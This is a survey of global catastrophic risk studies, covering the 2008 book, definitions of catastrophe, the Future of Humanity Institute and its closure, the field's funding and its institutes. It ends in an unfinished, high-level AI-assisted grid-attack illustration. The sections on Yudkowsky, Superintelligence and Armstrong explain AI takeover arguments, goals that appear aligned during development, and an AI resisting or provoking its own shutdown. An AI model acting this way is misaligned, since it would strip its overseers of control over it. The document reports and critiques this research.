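# Global catastrophic risk studies and its view of AI

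## The 2008 book and what counts as a global catastrophe

Global catastrophic risk studies is a field of research on events that could seriously damage human well-being across the world. Its usual subjects include nuclear war, pandemics, asteroid impacts, volcanic super-eruptions, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI). Some of these events would kill a great many people and leave the survivors to rebuild. Others could end the human species or permanently ruin its prospects, a danger researchers call existential risk. The field is small. A handful of institutes in Oxford, Cambridge and the United States built it up after 2000, drawing on philosophy, physics, economics and the study of disasters.

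The worry is older. In 1945 scientists who had worked on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Two years later its cover carried the first Doomsday Clock, on which midnight stands for the destruction of the world. *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) follows the movement through the Russell–Einstein Manifesto of 1955, whose signatories warned that hydrogen bombs might end the human race, to the Pugwash Conferences. These conferences got Cold War rivals talking and helped make arms treaties possible. Most of the scientists in the movement worked on one danger at a time.

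In *Existential Risks*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) grouped the dangers under one concept. He defined an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Under the second half of this definition, humanity could survive and still suffer an existential catastrophe, for instance if civilisation collapsed and never recovered. Bostrom also proposed describing the size of any risk by its scope (how many people it threatens), intensity (how badly each would suffer) and probability. Beard and Torres (2024) date the field's beginning to this paper in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field up to 2020.

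### The book and the conference

Six years later, Bostrom and Milan Cirkovic, an astrophysicist from Belgrade, widened the scope to include disasters from which humanity could recover. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) conceded that their topics, which included volcanoes, tyrannies and runaway experiments, might seem unrelated. They defended the grouping partly on the grounds that some of these risks cause harm in similar ways. An asteroid impact, a super-eruption and a nuclear war would each throw soot and fine particles into the atmosphere and disturb the climate, so research on one is relevant to the others. A pandemic or an act of nuclear terrorism would also do much of its harm indirectly, through the breakdown of social order. They also argued that money and attention are scarce, and that people who study one danger in isolation cannot tell whether it deserves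 more of them than other dangers do, or whether a precaution against it makes another danger worse.

*Global Catastrophic Risks* has twenty-two chapters in four parts. Twenty-six experts wrote it, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's page on the book. The first part gives background on the far future of the universe, the psychology of apocalyptic belief, errors of judgement, insurance and public policy. The second covers risks from nature, including volcanoes, comets and radiation from exploding stars. The third, on unintended consequences, covers climate change, pandemics, physics experiments and social collapse, and has one chapter on AI. The last, on hostile acts, covers nuclear war, nuclear terrorism, biotechnology, nanotechnology and totalitarianism. Bostrom and Cirkovic treated these categories as loose. They pointed out that an earthquake is a natural event, but people decide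 where and how to build, and earthquakes would do little damage if everyone lived in tents.

The editors' rule for including a risk mattered more than the headings they used. They included serious dangers even when there was little data about them. Researchers can study asteroid risk by counting craters and tracking orbits, but they have no comparable data for a biological attack or a worldwide dictatorship, so they have to rely on analogy, plausibility and judgement. The editors thought it "misplaced scientism" to leave such dangers out, since some of the largest might be among them. They also counted risks that may exist only in our ignorance. If nobody knows whether a lion is in a cave, it can be rational to stay outside, even though the cave may turn out to be empty. Nor did they treat humanity's survival so far as proof of safety. Cirkovic's chapter explains that no one can observe the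 extinction of their own species, so human survival to date is weak evidence that extinction is unlikely. The editors' rule allowed them to include hypothetical technologies such as AI, but it also meant accepting estimates based on thin evidence.

Two weeks after publication, the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom had founded at Oxford in 2005, held a conference under the book's title at the university's Saïd Business School. It ran from 17 to 20 July 2008, with a reception for the book on the first evening. Most of the speakers had written chapters, and the sessions had nearly the same headings as the book's four parts. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Conference* (2008), the aim was to survey the main risks and discuss the methods common to them. The institute hoped to raise academic interest in what it called a "neglected area". It ran an informal survey on the risks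 during the meeting.

### How the two kinds of risk fit together

A diagram in the book's introduction plots risks by scope and intensity. Scope runs from personal through local and global to "trans-generational", which covers everyone who could ever live. Intensity runs from imperceptible through endurable to terminal. The loss of one hair is personal and imperceptible, a recession in one country is local and endurable, and the 1918 influenza was global and endurable. Global catastrophic risks are those that are global or trans-generational in scope and endurable or terminal in intensity. Existential risks are an especially severe subset of these.

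Bostrom redrew the grid in 2013. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the United Nations disaster office and the International Science Council, reproduces the later version. Its worst ordinary degree of severity is "crushing", and it adds a level of scope, "pan-generational", above the trans-generational. The added level ranks disasters that harm all future generations above those that harm several generations and then pass. Existential risks occupy the extreme of both scales, and global catastrophic risks extend a step or two below them.

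With definitions this loose, existential risks are almost automatically a subset of global catastrophic risks, because anything that permanently destroys humanity's prospects also does serious damage worldwide. A global catastrophe that people recover from is not existential. The subset relation may not hold if the definition sets a minimum death toll. A permanent world dictatorship that killed relatively few people could be existential in Bostrom's sense and still fall below the threshold. Sundaram and Mani describe existential risks as a subset, but their working definition limits global catastrophic risks to events that are less severe than existential ones and still allow recovery. Read strictly, this definition makes the two categories mutually exclusive.

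Bostrom and Cirkovic list the Nazi genocides and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward among past global catastrophes, but their diagram classes genocide as a local risk, outside the part that marks global catastrophic risks. They seem to have judged these past events by the number of dead rather than by geographical reach.

### Where the line falls

The figure of 10 million deaths is the best-known part of the book's definition, and later writers often misread it. Bostrom and Cirkovic wrote that a disaster with 10,000 deaths or 10 billion dollars of damage would not qualify, and that one with 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of losses would. Between these, "the definition is vague", and they saw no need for a precise cut-off. So 10 million is the upper end of a grey zone. Within a year, Baum (2009), in *Review of: Global Catastrophic Risks*, gave the figures as a rough minimum,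 and Sundaram and Mani do the same. The editors partly invited this reading, because their list of historical examples includes only disasters with more than 10 million dead.

Later definitions set a much higher threshold. In a 2016 report for the Global Challenges Foundation, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues put it at the death of about 10% of the world's population, or comparable damage. Luke Kemp and colleagues raised it to 25% in 2022 and added a second condition, severe disruption of critical systems such as food supply within years or decades. They wanted a category for events without historical precedent, and kept 10% for what they called global decimation. Seth Baum and Itsuki Handoh used no death threshold in their 2014 definition. They defined a global catastrophe as an event that exceeds the resilience of the global human system, meaning its capacity to adapt, and pushes it into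 a significantly worse state.

Two pandemics show how far apart these definitions are. Sundaram and Mani give a range of about 7 million to as many as 20 million deaths from COVID-19, or 0.09% to 0.26% of a population of 7.8 billion. Their highest estimate for the 1918 influenza is 100 million deaths, or 5.4% of humanity at the time. It would have had to kill about 185 million people to reach 10%.

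The Black Death is harder to classify because sources disagree about how many people it killed. Sundaram and Mani put the loss at more than half of the world's population, while Wikipedia's article *Global catastrophic risk* gives 10%. If roughly 450 million people were alive in the 1340s, that is a difference between more than 225 million deaths and about 45 million. The lower figure is far more plausible, because historians have proposed losses of around half for Europe, but most people lived elsewhere. The higher figure would also contradict Kemp and colleagues, who chose 25% as the threshold for a loss that has never happened and named the Black Death as a plausible example of their 10% class.

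| Definition | COVID-19 | 1918 influenza | Black Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million deaths (2008) | Yes on the high count; grey zone on the low | Yes | Yes |
| 10% of humanity (2016) | No | No | Yes, but only just on the lower figure |
| 25% and failure of critical systems (2022) | No | No | No on the lower figure; possibly on the higher |
| Resilience exceeded (2014) | Probably not | Probably not | Arguable |

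The last row is a matter of judgement. COVID-19 disrupted work, trade and schooling almost everywhere, but food supplies and governments mostly held, and the world also returned to growth after 1918. The plague changed European society for generations, but it is unclear whether the fourteenth century had a single global system whose resilience could fail. Baum and Handoh's definition comes closest to explaining what makes an event a catastrophe, but it is also the hardest to apply, because careful people could still disagree about a case long after the event.

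A fixed number of deaths is easy to apply, but the share of humanity it represents changes with population. Ten million people were about 2% of humanity in the 1340s and little more than 0.1% in 2020, when a 10% threshold would have meant 780 million deaths. The choice of threshold also determines how many past catastrophes the field can study. Many events meet the 2008 figure, including the Taiping Rebellion and both world wars, but there may be none that meet a 25% threshold, apart from a much-disputed collapse of the early human population after the eruption of Mount Toba. Two estimates of the chance of "global catastrophe" are therefore comparable only if they define it the same way.

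### Three waves

The disagreement over thresholds stems from a disagreement over what makes a catastrophe bad. Beard and Torres divide the field into three overlapping waves and treat the nuclear scientists and the environmentalists who followed them as its prehistory.

Beard and Torres begin the first wave with Bostrom's 2002 paper. This wave combined transhumanism with total utilitarianism. Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits, such as ageing and the present range of human intelligence. Total utilitarians hold that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of well-being, so additional happy lives count as a gain. Together, these ideas make the future enormously valuable. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars and that each could support some 10¹⁰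 people, or 10²³ people per century in total. With simulated minds the figure rises to 10³⁸. By that measure even the worst wars and plagues of history are, in his phrase, "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", and what counts is whether humanity reaches such a future. The technologies needed to reach it could also destroy humanity, which explains much of the first wave's attention to AI and nanotechnology. Beard and Torres object that few people share these values and that a field built on them will struggle to win allies.

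The second wave came with effective altruism, a movement that grew up after 2009 and uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. Its members rank causes by how important, neglected and tractable they are. Many started with global poverty and moved on to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists argue that future people matter as much as people alive now, that there could be vastly more of them, and that some things done today, especially preventing extinction, affect whether and how they will live. Using the same ranking, many longtermists put the control of advanced AI ahead of climate change, mainly because so few people were working on it.

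Much of the argument depends on expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Bostrom has suggested that the future could hold 10⁵⁴ years of life. If that figure has even a 1% chance of being right, the expected total is at least 10⁵² years. Cutting the risk of losing them by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point is then worth 10³² years, whereas the hundred billion or so people who have lived so far had fewer than 10¹³ years between them. Some accept this conclusion. Others think it shows that the method is wrong, because the same reasoning would oblige us to obey any stranger who promised a large enough benefit, however unlikely the stranger was to deliver it. Despite this disagreement, the movement's money did a great deal to turn a small specialism in philosophy into a set of research centres.

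Third-wave researchers focus less on the distant future and more on how societies fail. Baum and Handoh's paper is an early example. Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas, three scholars of disaster law and policy, distinguish the hazard that sets off the harm, the vulnerability that lets it do damage, and the exposure that connects the two. In a super-eruption, the eruption is the hazard, dependence on harvests is the vulnerability, and the loss of sunlight is the exposure. On this account, a fragile enough society could collapse after a fairly small shock. Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and policy researcher, complains that the field has preferred "sexy" risks, which are sudden, technological and easy to assign to a discipline, over slow and messy ones such as soil loss. She also argues that extinction is bad because of the suffering of the people who would go through it. On that view,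 the gap between existential and lesser catastrophes is smaller, which strengthens the case for a broad field.

Sundaram and Mani cite Beard and Torres's scheme but divide the history differently. They place Bostrom's early work in the second wave, together with effective altruism and longtermism, which in effect makes the worried scientists the first wave rather than forerunners. This merger hides a real change, because effective altruists had no prior commitment to transhumanism and brought in many people who had never been transhumanists.

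The 2008 book is hard to place in either version. Beard and Torres cite its division by type of cause as typical of the first wave, in which researchers traced each disaster to a trigger and looked for ways to remove it. But the book also has a chapter on interdependent infrastructure and another on social collapse, and the editors' remarks about earthquakes and tents would fit in the third wave.

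## The Future of Humanity Institute and the rise of AI in the field

Only one of the twenty-two chapters in the 2008 book was about AI. That chapter was written by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who had founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an American research charity, in 2000. He wanted to build a benevolent, or "Friendly", superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans in almost every field of thought. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) describes how the charity later gave up this plan and worked on the dangers of such a machine instead.

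In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that human minds are a tiny sample of possible minds, so there is no general answer to what AIs will want. People tend to make the mistake of picturing AI as a kind of person, with human ambitions and resentments. An AI could harm people without hating them, simply by pursuing some other goal and finding a use for the matter in their bodies. Yudkowsky concluded that forecasts about AI in general are of little use, and that researchers should instead work out how to build one particular system that they have good reason to expect will have good effects.

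He thought such a project could go wrong even if its builders had good intentions. They might choose a bad goal, such as a political system that they wrongly believed would make everyone happy, or they might choose a good goal and fail to put it into the machine. He illustrated the second, technical failure with a story, possibly a legend, about the US Army. Researchers trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. It passed their tests but failed in the army's own trials. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather instead of the tanks. Similarly, an AI could seem to share its builders' goals during development and turn out to have learned something else once circumstances changed.

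Yudkowsky's case that this might happen quickly rests on an analogy with nuclear fission. In Enrico Fermi's first reactor, in 1942, each generation of neutrons was 1.0006 times as large as the one before. A few of the neutrons emerged only after several seconds, which stretched the average generation to about a tenth of a second. At that rate the reaction doubled every two minutes, or about every 1,200 generations. Without the delayed neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI able to improve its own design could cross a similar threshold. If each improvement led on average to slightly more than one further improvement, progress could become extremely fast, even if research had been slow until then. The statistician I. J. Good had called this an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s. Fermi had measured his multiplication factor, but in 2008 nobody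 had a comparable measurement for AI.

### From a chapter to a bestseller

The Future of Humanity Institute had other priorities at the time. In its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Anders Sandberg (2024), one of its first researchers, recalls that it had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom and spent much of its time on the ethics of human enhancement, partly because the European Union was paying for that work. AI was one of several topics at the 2008 conference, where Yudkowsky spoke. By 2010 the staff had decided that enhancement mattered less over the coming years than catastrophic risk and AI, and they wound down most of their enhancement work.

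Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009. Its chapter on AI grew until it replaced the rest of the project, and he published it in 2014 as *Superintelligence*.

The book's core argument depends on two claims about goals. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. Intelligence here means skill at prediction and planning, so a system could plan very well and still pursue something worthless. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, because nearly any goal is easier to reach for an agent that keeps running, keeps its goal unchanged, improves its abilities and acquires resources. Bostrom added that the first superintelligence might get so far ahead that nobody could stop it. Unless its goal properly included human welfare, it would have reason to take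 resources that people need and to prevent them from interfering. The result could be human extinction or an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will.

His best-known illustration is an AI that turns the Earth into a factory because its only task is to make as many paperclips as possible. Burden and colleagues explain why a more modest instruction would not remove the problem. Suppose the AI has to make one million paperclips and then shut down. It can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly, so it has a reason to count again, and eventually to convert the planet into counting equipment.

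Burden and colleagues also question the assumption that a superintelligence would act to maximise some quantity. Humans are the most generally intelligent beings we know, and they do not obviously behave this way. Eric Drexler, an engineer at the institute, developed a related objection in 2019. He argued that people could get most of the benefits of superintelligence from a collection of specialised AI services, with little need for a single agent with its own goals. That would lower the risk only if developers did not build such agents as well.

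In 2022, Vincent Müller, who had helped run the institute's AI conferences, and Michael Cannon made the more basic objection that *Superintelligence* uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. They argued that the claim that humans would lose control requires a general intelligence, one that can think about anything, including whether its goals are worth having, while the orthogonality thesis requires only skill at finding means to a given end. If so, the two premises do not combine into a valid argument. A defender of Bostrom can answer that skill at finding means might be enough to defeat human opposition, and that a system able to question its goals need not reject them. This reply seems right about validity, but it leaves open how likely such a system is. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thought Bostrom and Yudkowsky had shown that disaster was possible and then treated it as likely.

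The book found readers far beyond philosophy, and Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it. The journalist Tom Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that Sam Altman, later the head of OpenAI, called the book "the best thing I've seen" on the subject. The timing also helped, because larger neural networks had brought rapid progress in image recognition and games from 2012, and readers in 2014 could see AI improving. Bostrom had started writing before this progress, and he based his case on reasoning about hypothetical machines rather than on the behaviour of existing ones.

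### The institute reorganises around AI

In January 2011 the institute held its first conference explicitly about AI. Attendees received an early manuscript of *Superintelligence*, and the speakers included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, then a newly founded AI company. The institute then hired its first technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012.

Their work turned Bostrom's worries into problems that others could study. In 2015, for example, Armstrong analysed the shutdown button with Yudkowsky and two colleagues from Yudkowsky's charity, by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A system has a reason to stop people from pressing the button if its designers give shutdown a low value, and a reason to make people press it if they give shutdown a high value. Burden and colleagues explain that making the system indifferent to shutdown does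 not work either, because it can then take large risks and fall back on shutdown whenever they turn out badly.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman also built a mathematical model of a race to develop AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses how much of it to give up for safety. The fastest team wins, and the chance of disaster depends on how careful that team was. More teams and greater hostility between them can both increase the danger, because a team that expects to lose by being careful has a reason to take less care. In the model, the danger also grows when teams know more about one another's capabilities. The model leaves out many factors, including governments that could penalise carelessness, but it shows how developers who all want safety could still produce an unsafe system.

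In 2017 the political scientist Allan Dafoe joined the Future of Humanity Institute to set up a programme on the governance of AI, meaning the rules and institutions that shape how people develop and use it. Its researchers studied China's AI industry, helped write a widely read 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, and proposed that companies commit in advance to share any enormous profits from the technology. The programme became the institute's largest team, but left Oxford in 2021 to escape the Faculty of Philosophy's administrative restrictions and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI.

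At its peak, shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic, the institute had about 40 staff, plus visitors and interns. AI was its largest subject but not its only one. It had a team on biological threats, and Toby Ord wrote *The Precipice*, a survey of many existential risks, there. Sandberg gives the main sources of money:

| Source | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School, first grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
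| Oxford Martin School, future technology programme | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| Private donors | Before 2016 | £0.76 million |
| Future of Life Institute, an American charity | 2015 | $1.8 million |
| European Research Council | After 2014 | €2 million |
| Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker close to effective altruism | 2017 | £1.6 million |
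| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3 million |

The first four sources provided about £4.2 million over roughly a decade. Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant was more than three times as large, although the institute never spent much of it because the faculty limited hiring. AI had already been a main subject for several years, so the large grants expanded existing work.

### The closure

The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, it blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the Faculty of Philosophy. The faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020, and in late 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Sandberg describes a "gradual suffocation" in which researchers left and the institute could not replace them. He reports that it once took 308 emails to get a small grant into the institute's account after both the funder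 and the university had approved it. He also admits that the institute's leaders neglected relations with the faculty, misjudged how their messages would come across and kept an informal structure for too long.

Ough found people who put more weight on these faults. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former manager at the institute, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff travelled without risk assessments and left the faculty paying for a guest's forgotten SIM card. Philosophers in the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued ideas that might change the world. The institute had also grown larger than the faculty that housed it. In 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned with a letter saying that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of the institute's relationship with the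 university. The Global Priorities Institute, a more conventional centre with similar interests, was in the same faculty and outlived the Future of Humanity Institute, which suggests that the subject matter was not the main difficulty.

Other critics objected to the institute's ideas. In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for a 1996 email in which he had asserted that black people were less intelligent than white people and had used a racial slur. Émile Torres, co-author of the history of the field's three waves and by then an opponent of longtermism, had found the email and was about to make it public. Torres and others took the email and the apology as evidence that longtermism is rooted in eugenics. Cherwell put the accusation in a headline, *Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids' shut down by Oxford University*. Oxford suspended Bostrom, investigated, and told him in August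 2023 that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. *End of the Future of Humanity*, a commentary from the Center for Genetics and Society, a group critical of genetic enhancement, calls the institute's ideas "pernicious ideologies". It also speculates that Oxford was influenced by the disgrace of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and donor to effective altruism.

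The freeze began in 2020, two years before Bankman-Fried's business collapsed and more than two years before the email became public, so neither scandal can have caused it. Either could have made the university less willing to rescue the institute afterwards. Bostrom says Oxford cited a lack of administrative capacity and denied any connection with the email. Oxford's public statement gives no specific reason, but the university has not contradicted him.

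### How much of the field is about AI

One institute's turn to AI does not show that the whole field followed. In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) tried to measure whether it had, using OpenAlex, an open catalogue of academic publications. On 3 July 2024 they collected all 3,437 documents in the catalogue that mentioned "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk". They grouped these by their reference lists, because two papers that cite the same works are probably about similar things. A shared reference counted for less if many documents cited it, so two papers that cite the same obscure study of crop failure are more strongly linked than two that cite Bostrom's 2002 article, which a great many do.

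About half of the documents had too little in common with the rest to join the network. The researchers read these separately for anything important. They also removed groups that used "existential risk" in an unrelated sense, for instance when discussing a patient's illness. This left 1,105 documents in ten clusters: foundations, AI, climate change, governance, pandemics, transhumanism, food security and resilience, risk management, reasoning about risk, and emerging biotechnologies.

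AI was the largest subject, usually accounting for about a quarter of the documents published in a year, with climate change a close second. Papers in nearly all the other clusters also discuss AI to some extent. The literature grew from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. Over that period the clusters' shares stayed fairly stable, apart from a decline in governance, a rise in pandemic research in 2020 and the appearance of food security in 2015. Jehn and colleagues also write that attention to AI "has intensified over time". The number of AI papers rose, but their yearly figures do not show AI steadily displacing other subjects after 2010.

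The count underestimates both AI research and work on older dangers. It misses much of the technical research on AI safety because researchers often publish it on online forums rather than in journals. Scientists have studied nuclear war since 1945, but it has no cluster of its own because they built up a separate literature before anyone used the phrase "global catastrophic risk". Research on asteroids and ecosystem collapse is almost absent too. AI's lead therefore reflects partly what researchers study and partly which of them use the field's vocabulary. The data stop in mid-2024, so they cannot show whether the balance has changed since.

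Other measures from the same study give different rankings. *Superintelligence* has more citations than the 2002 paper, the 2008 book or *The Precipice*, so AI ranks first for influence. But many of the most published researchers work on food security. The two most prolific are Seth Baum, who writes mainly on the field's foundations, and David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after a disaster. Outside the field, AI gets little attention in some places. An earlier study by Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson found that 69% of the mentions of existential hazards in the United Nations digital library were about nuclear war.

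This literature comes from a narrow group of people. Authors in the United States and Britain produce around 60% of it, and most of the others live in rich countries such as Germany, Australia and Canada. About 75% of authors are men, judging by their first names, and so are all ten of the most prolific. The share of men is highest in food security, at around 85%, so the imbalance is not specific to AI. Only the pandemic and biotechnology clusters have close to equal numbers of men and women. Open Philanthropy funded the study, and several of its authors work at institutes in the field, but they openly criticise the field's neglect of nuclear war and ecosystems.

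Philanthropic funding also indicates the field's priorities. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the field's best-known large funder. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, cites an estimate that Open Philanthropy gave about $336 million to AI safety between 2017 and 2024, or 12% of the $2.8 billion it gave in total. The wiki puts funding for biological risks at more than $260 million. Both figures are second-hand and may not cover the same years, but they suggest that funding for AI safety exceeded funding for biological risks by less than a third. Most of the organisation's money went to other causes, including global health and animal welfare.

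Open Philanthropy's grant labels are not entirely reliable. Its grants for "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" include $3 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI in February 2025 and $5.4 million to Oxford for another AI governance group. But they also include $2.3 million to Global Shield for advocacy on global catastrophic risks in general, so a total of these grants counts some money for the wider field as money for AI.

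Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, reports that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, up more than 50% from 2024. The 12% estimate does not include this increase, so AI's current share could be considerably higher or lower. The largest grant that Coefficient Giving has announced was $276 million for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, funded jointly with the charity evaluator GiveWell. This was about four-fifths of the estimated AI safety total for 2017 to 2024.

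## Institutes that treat AI as one hazard among many

AI became the largest subject at the Future of Humanity Institute. Researchers at two other institutes, which opened a few years later and still operate, treated it as one hazard among many.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge was founded in 2012 by the philosopher Huw Price, the Astronomer Royal Martin Rees, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who later became an early investor in the AI company Anthropic. *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, a page from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, lists one research project on extreme technological risk, which includes AI, and another on the global environment. Much of the centre's best-known work belongs to the environmental project. Its researchers produced 24 publications in 2022, and the two that its funder singled out were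 about worst-case climate change and preparation for huge volcanic eruptions.

The centre's researchers tend to treat the size of a hazard as only part of the danger, as the work on volcanoes shows. Sundaram and Mani, who both work there, describe a 2021 study that looked for "pinch points", places where shipping lanes, submarine cables and other vital systems run close together near a volcano. A moderate eruption at a pinch point could do more harm worldwide than a much larger one elsewhere.

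The centre's position within the university has been less secure than its reputation. The Future of Life Institute funded a five-year director's post, according to *University of Cambridge* (2023), its note on a $1 million grant. Matthew Connelly took up the post in July 2023 and left after about a year and a half to lead AI initiatives at Columbia University. In *Director (Fixed term)* (2024), the centre advertised for a successor for one year only, with the possibility of a permanent job if its new master's degree, the MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience, succeeded. The first students arrived in 2025. By May 2026 the director was S. M. Amadae, a political scientist who has written on game theory and nuclear deterrence. The University of Cambridge, in *Articles about 'S.M Amadae'*, introduced her with news of an open course on nuclear weapons. Teaching may make the centre more secure within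 its university than the Oxford institute was, since that institute depended on research grants and lost its faculty's support.

### A think tank from the risk profession

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute is an American think tank independent of any university. Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded it in 2011 after meeting at a conference of the Society for Risk Analysis, whose members study dangers ranging from food poisoning to reactor accidents. They brought the profession's methods to the institute. To study the probability of nuclear war, for instance, Baum and his colleagues described 14 ways a war could start and collected 60 relevant historical incidents.

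Like the 2008 book's editors, they argued for studying hazards together. Nuclear explosives, for example, could push an asteroid off course, but a country that kept them ready for this purpose might alarm its rivals. In a 2019 paper, Baum asked whether such a programme would reduce the risk of a collision by more than it increased the risk of war, a question that a specialist in asteroids alone would have little reason to consider.

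Funders have shown limited interest in this kind of work. The institute's *2024 Annual Report* described "our smallest team ever". The core team had peaked at five in 2021 and 2022, and Baum was its only member after Barrett left for the US Department of Homeland Security. Baum considered closing the institute. He blamed an environment that favored work on single risks, but took full responsibility for the decline.

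In 2026 the institute held a symposium on world peace and published a report on how armed forces affect catastrophic risk. By then, Baum's interests had moved towards politics. On his website, Baum (2026) argues that experts like himself have weakened democracy by advising officials directly and leaving out ordinary citizens. He now wants to help citizens organise, and cites the American campaign for nuclear arms control in the 1980s and current opposition to data centres as evidence that organising works. He also sits on the Cambridge centre's advisory board, according to his *Bio*.

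### Three questions about a catastrophe

Six Cambridge researchers set out a general method in 2018. Avin, Wintle and colleagues, in *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, observed that earlier work had mostly traced a path from one event to mass death. They proposed asking three questions about any scenario:

1. Which critical system fails?
2. How does the failure spread around the world?
3. Why do people fail to prevent or contain it?

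A critical system is one whose disturbance beyond some limit could significantly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. Critical systems range from physical conditions and the human body to ecosystems, food supply, health care and utilities, with higher-level systems relying on lower-level ones. The second question, how a failure spreads, matters because a failed harvest in one region is not a global catastrophe unless something carries the failure further. Wind, ocean currents, air travel and the internet can all spread harm, and things that copy themselves, such as viruses, computer worms and ideologies, can spread especially fast. Answers to the third question, why people fail to prevent or limit the harm, range from short-sighted individuals to weak treaties. The paper's example is the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011. Before the accident, the authorities that supervised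 Japan's nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting it.

Avin and colleagues' first example is a large asteroid strike. The critical system is the food supply, which fails because dust spreads through the atmosphere and blocks sunlight for too long. Prevention fails if nobody has the technology to deflect the asteroid, and mitigation fails if nobody can produce enough food without sunlight. Producing food without sunlight would also help after a super-eruption or a nuclear war. The 2008 book had already grouped these three hazards for a similar reason, but the classification gives researchers a procedure for finding other overlaps. Avin and colleagues add that a measure useful against several hazards does not automatically deserve priority, because its cost, its effectiveness and the probability of each hazard also matter.

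Their table applies the first two questions to eight scenarios, including "weaponised artificial intelligence". They left out the third because it would split each scenario into many. For example, a pandemic that begins with poor veterinary monitoring needs a different remedy from one that begins with a laboratory accident. Leaving out the third question is a gap, since human failures are often the easiest part to change.

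### Hazards inside a fragile system

A larger group, mostly from the same centre, has since tried to explain where the weaknesses come from. In *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (2025), Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues treat the world's economies, governments and supply networks as one global system and divide the risk into four parts. They keep hazard and vulnerability from the earlier scheme of Liu, Lauta and Maas, and add amplification and latent risk. Amplification turns an initial shock into far greater damage, as when one container ship blocked the Suez Canal in 2021 and cost billions of dollars in lost trade. Latent risk lies dormant until conditions change. For example, if people cooled the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, a war or pandemic that stopped the spraying would bring the warming back very quickly.

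They compare the global system to a ball resting in a valley. After a small shock the ball rolls back, but a large enough shock pushes it over the ridge and it doesn't return. Three trends may be making the valley shallower: closer connections between countries, less variety in things like crops and suppliers, and greater dependence on technology that no single person understands. Closer connections also make each part of the system less likely to fail, but when one part does fail, it can bring down all the others.

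AI appears in several parts of this model. It is a hazard that the global system produces, because a few companies have commercial and geopolitical reasons to race ahead. Farms that come to depend on AI add to vulnerability. AI could also destabilise economies or add to nuclear and biological dangers long before anyone builds a system with human-level general abilities.

The model is hard to test because it is so broad that almost any disaster can be described in its terms afterwards. Arnscheidt and colleagues acknowledge that it is not a complete causal model, and that researchers face "deep uncertainty", in which they know neither all the possible outcomes nor their probabilities. Researchers can use the model to decide where to look for weaknesses, but a government cannot use it to decide whether AI deserves more money than pandemics, the kind of comparison Bostrom and Cirkovic had hoped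 the field would make possible.

### An illustration: an attack on power grids

The following case illustrates the three questions and is not a forecast. Suppose a group uses AI to find flaws in the software that runs power stations and substations, then attacks grids in many countries at once.

Electricity is the first critical system to fail. Without it, water pumps, fuel stations, refrigeration and payment systems stop, and hospitals can operate only as long as their generators run.

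How the harm would spread is harder to explain. The grids of Europe and North America have no electrical connection, so a blackout in one cannot spread directly to the other. The attackers would need a common weakness, such as the same control software in many countries, or a worm that copied itself from one utility to the next. Places that still had power could suffer some of the harm if they relied on imported fuel, fertiliser or medicine.

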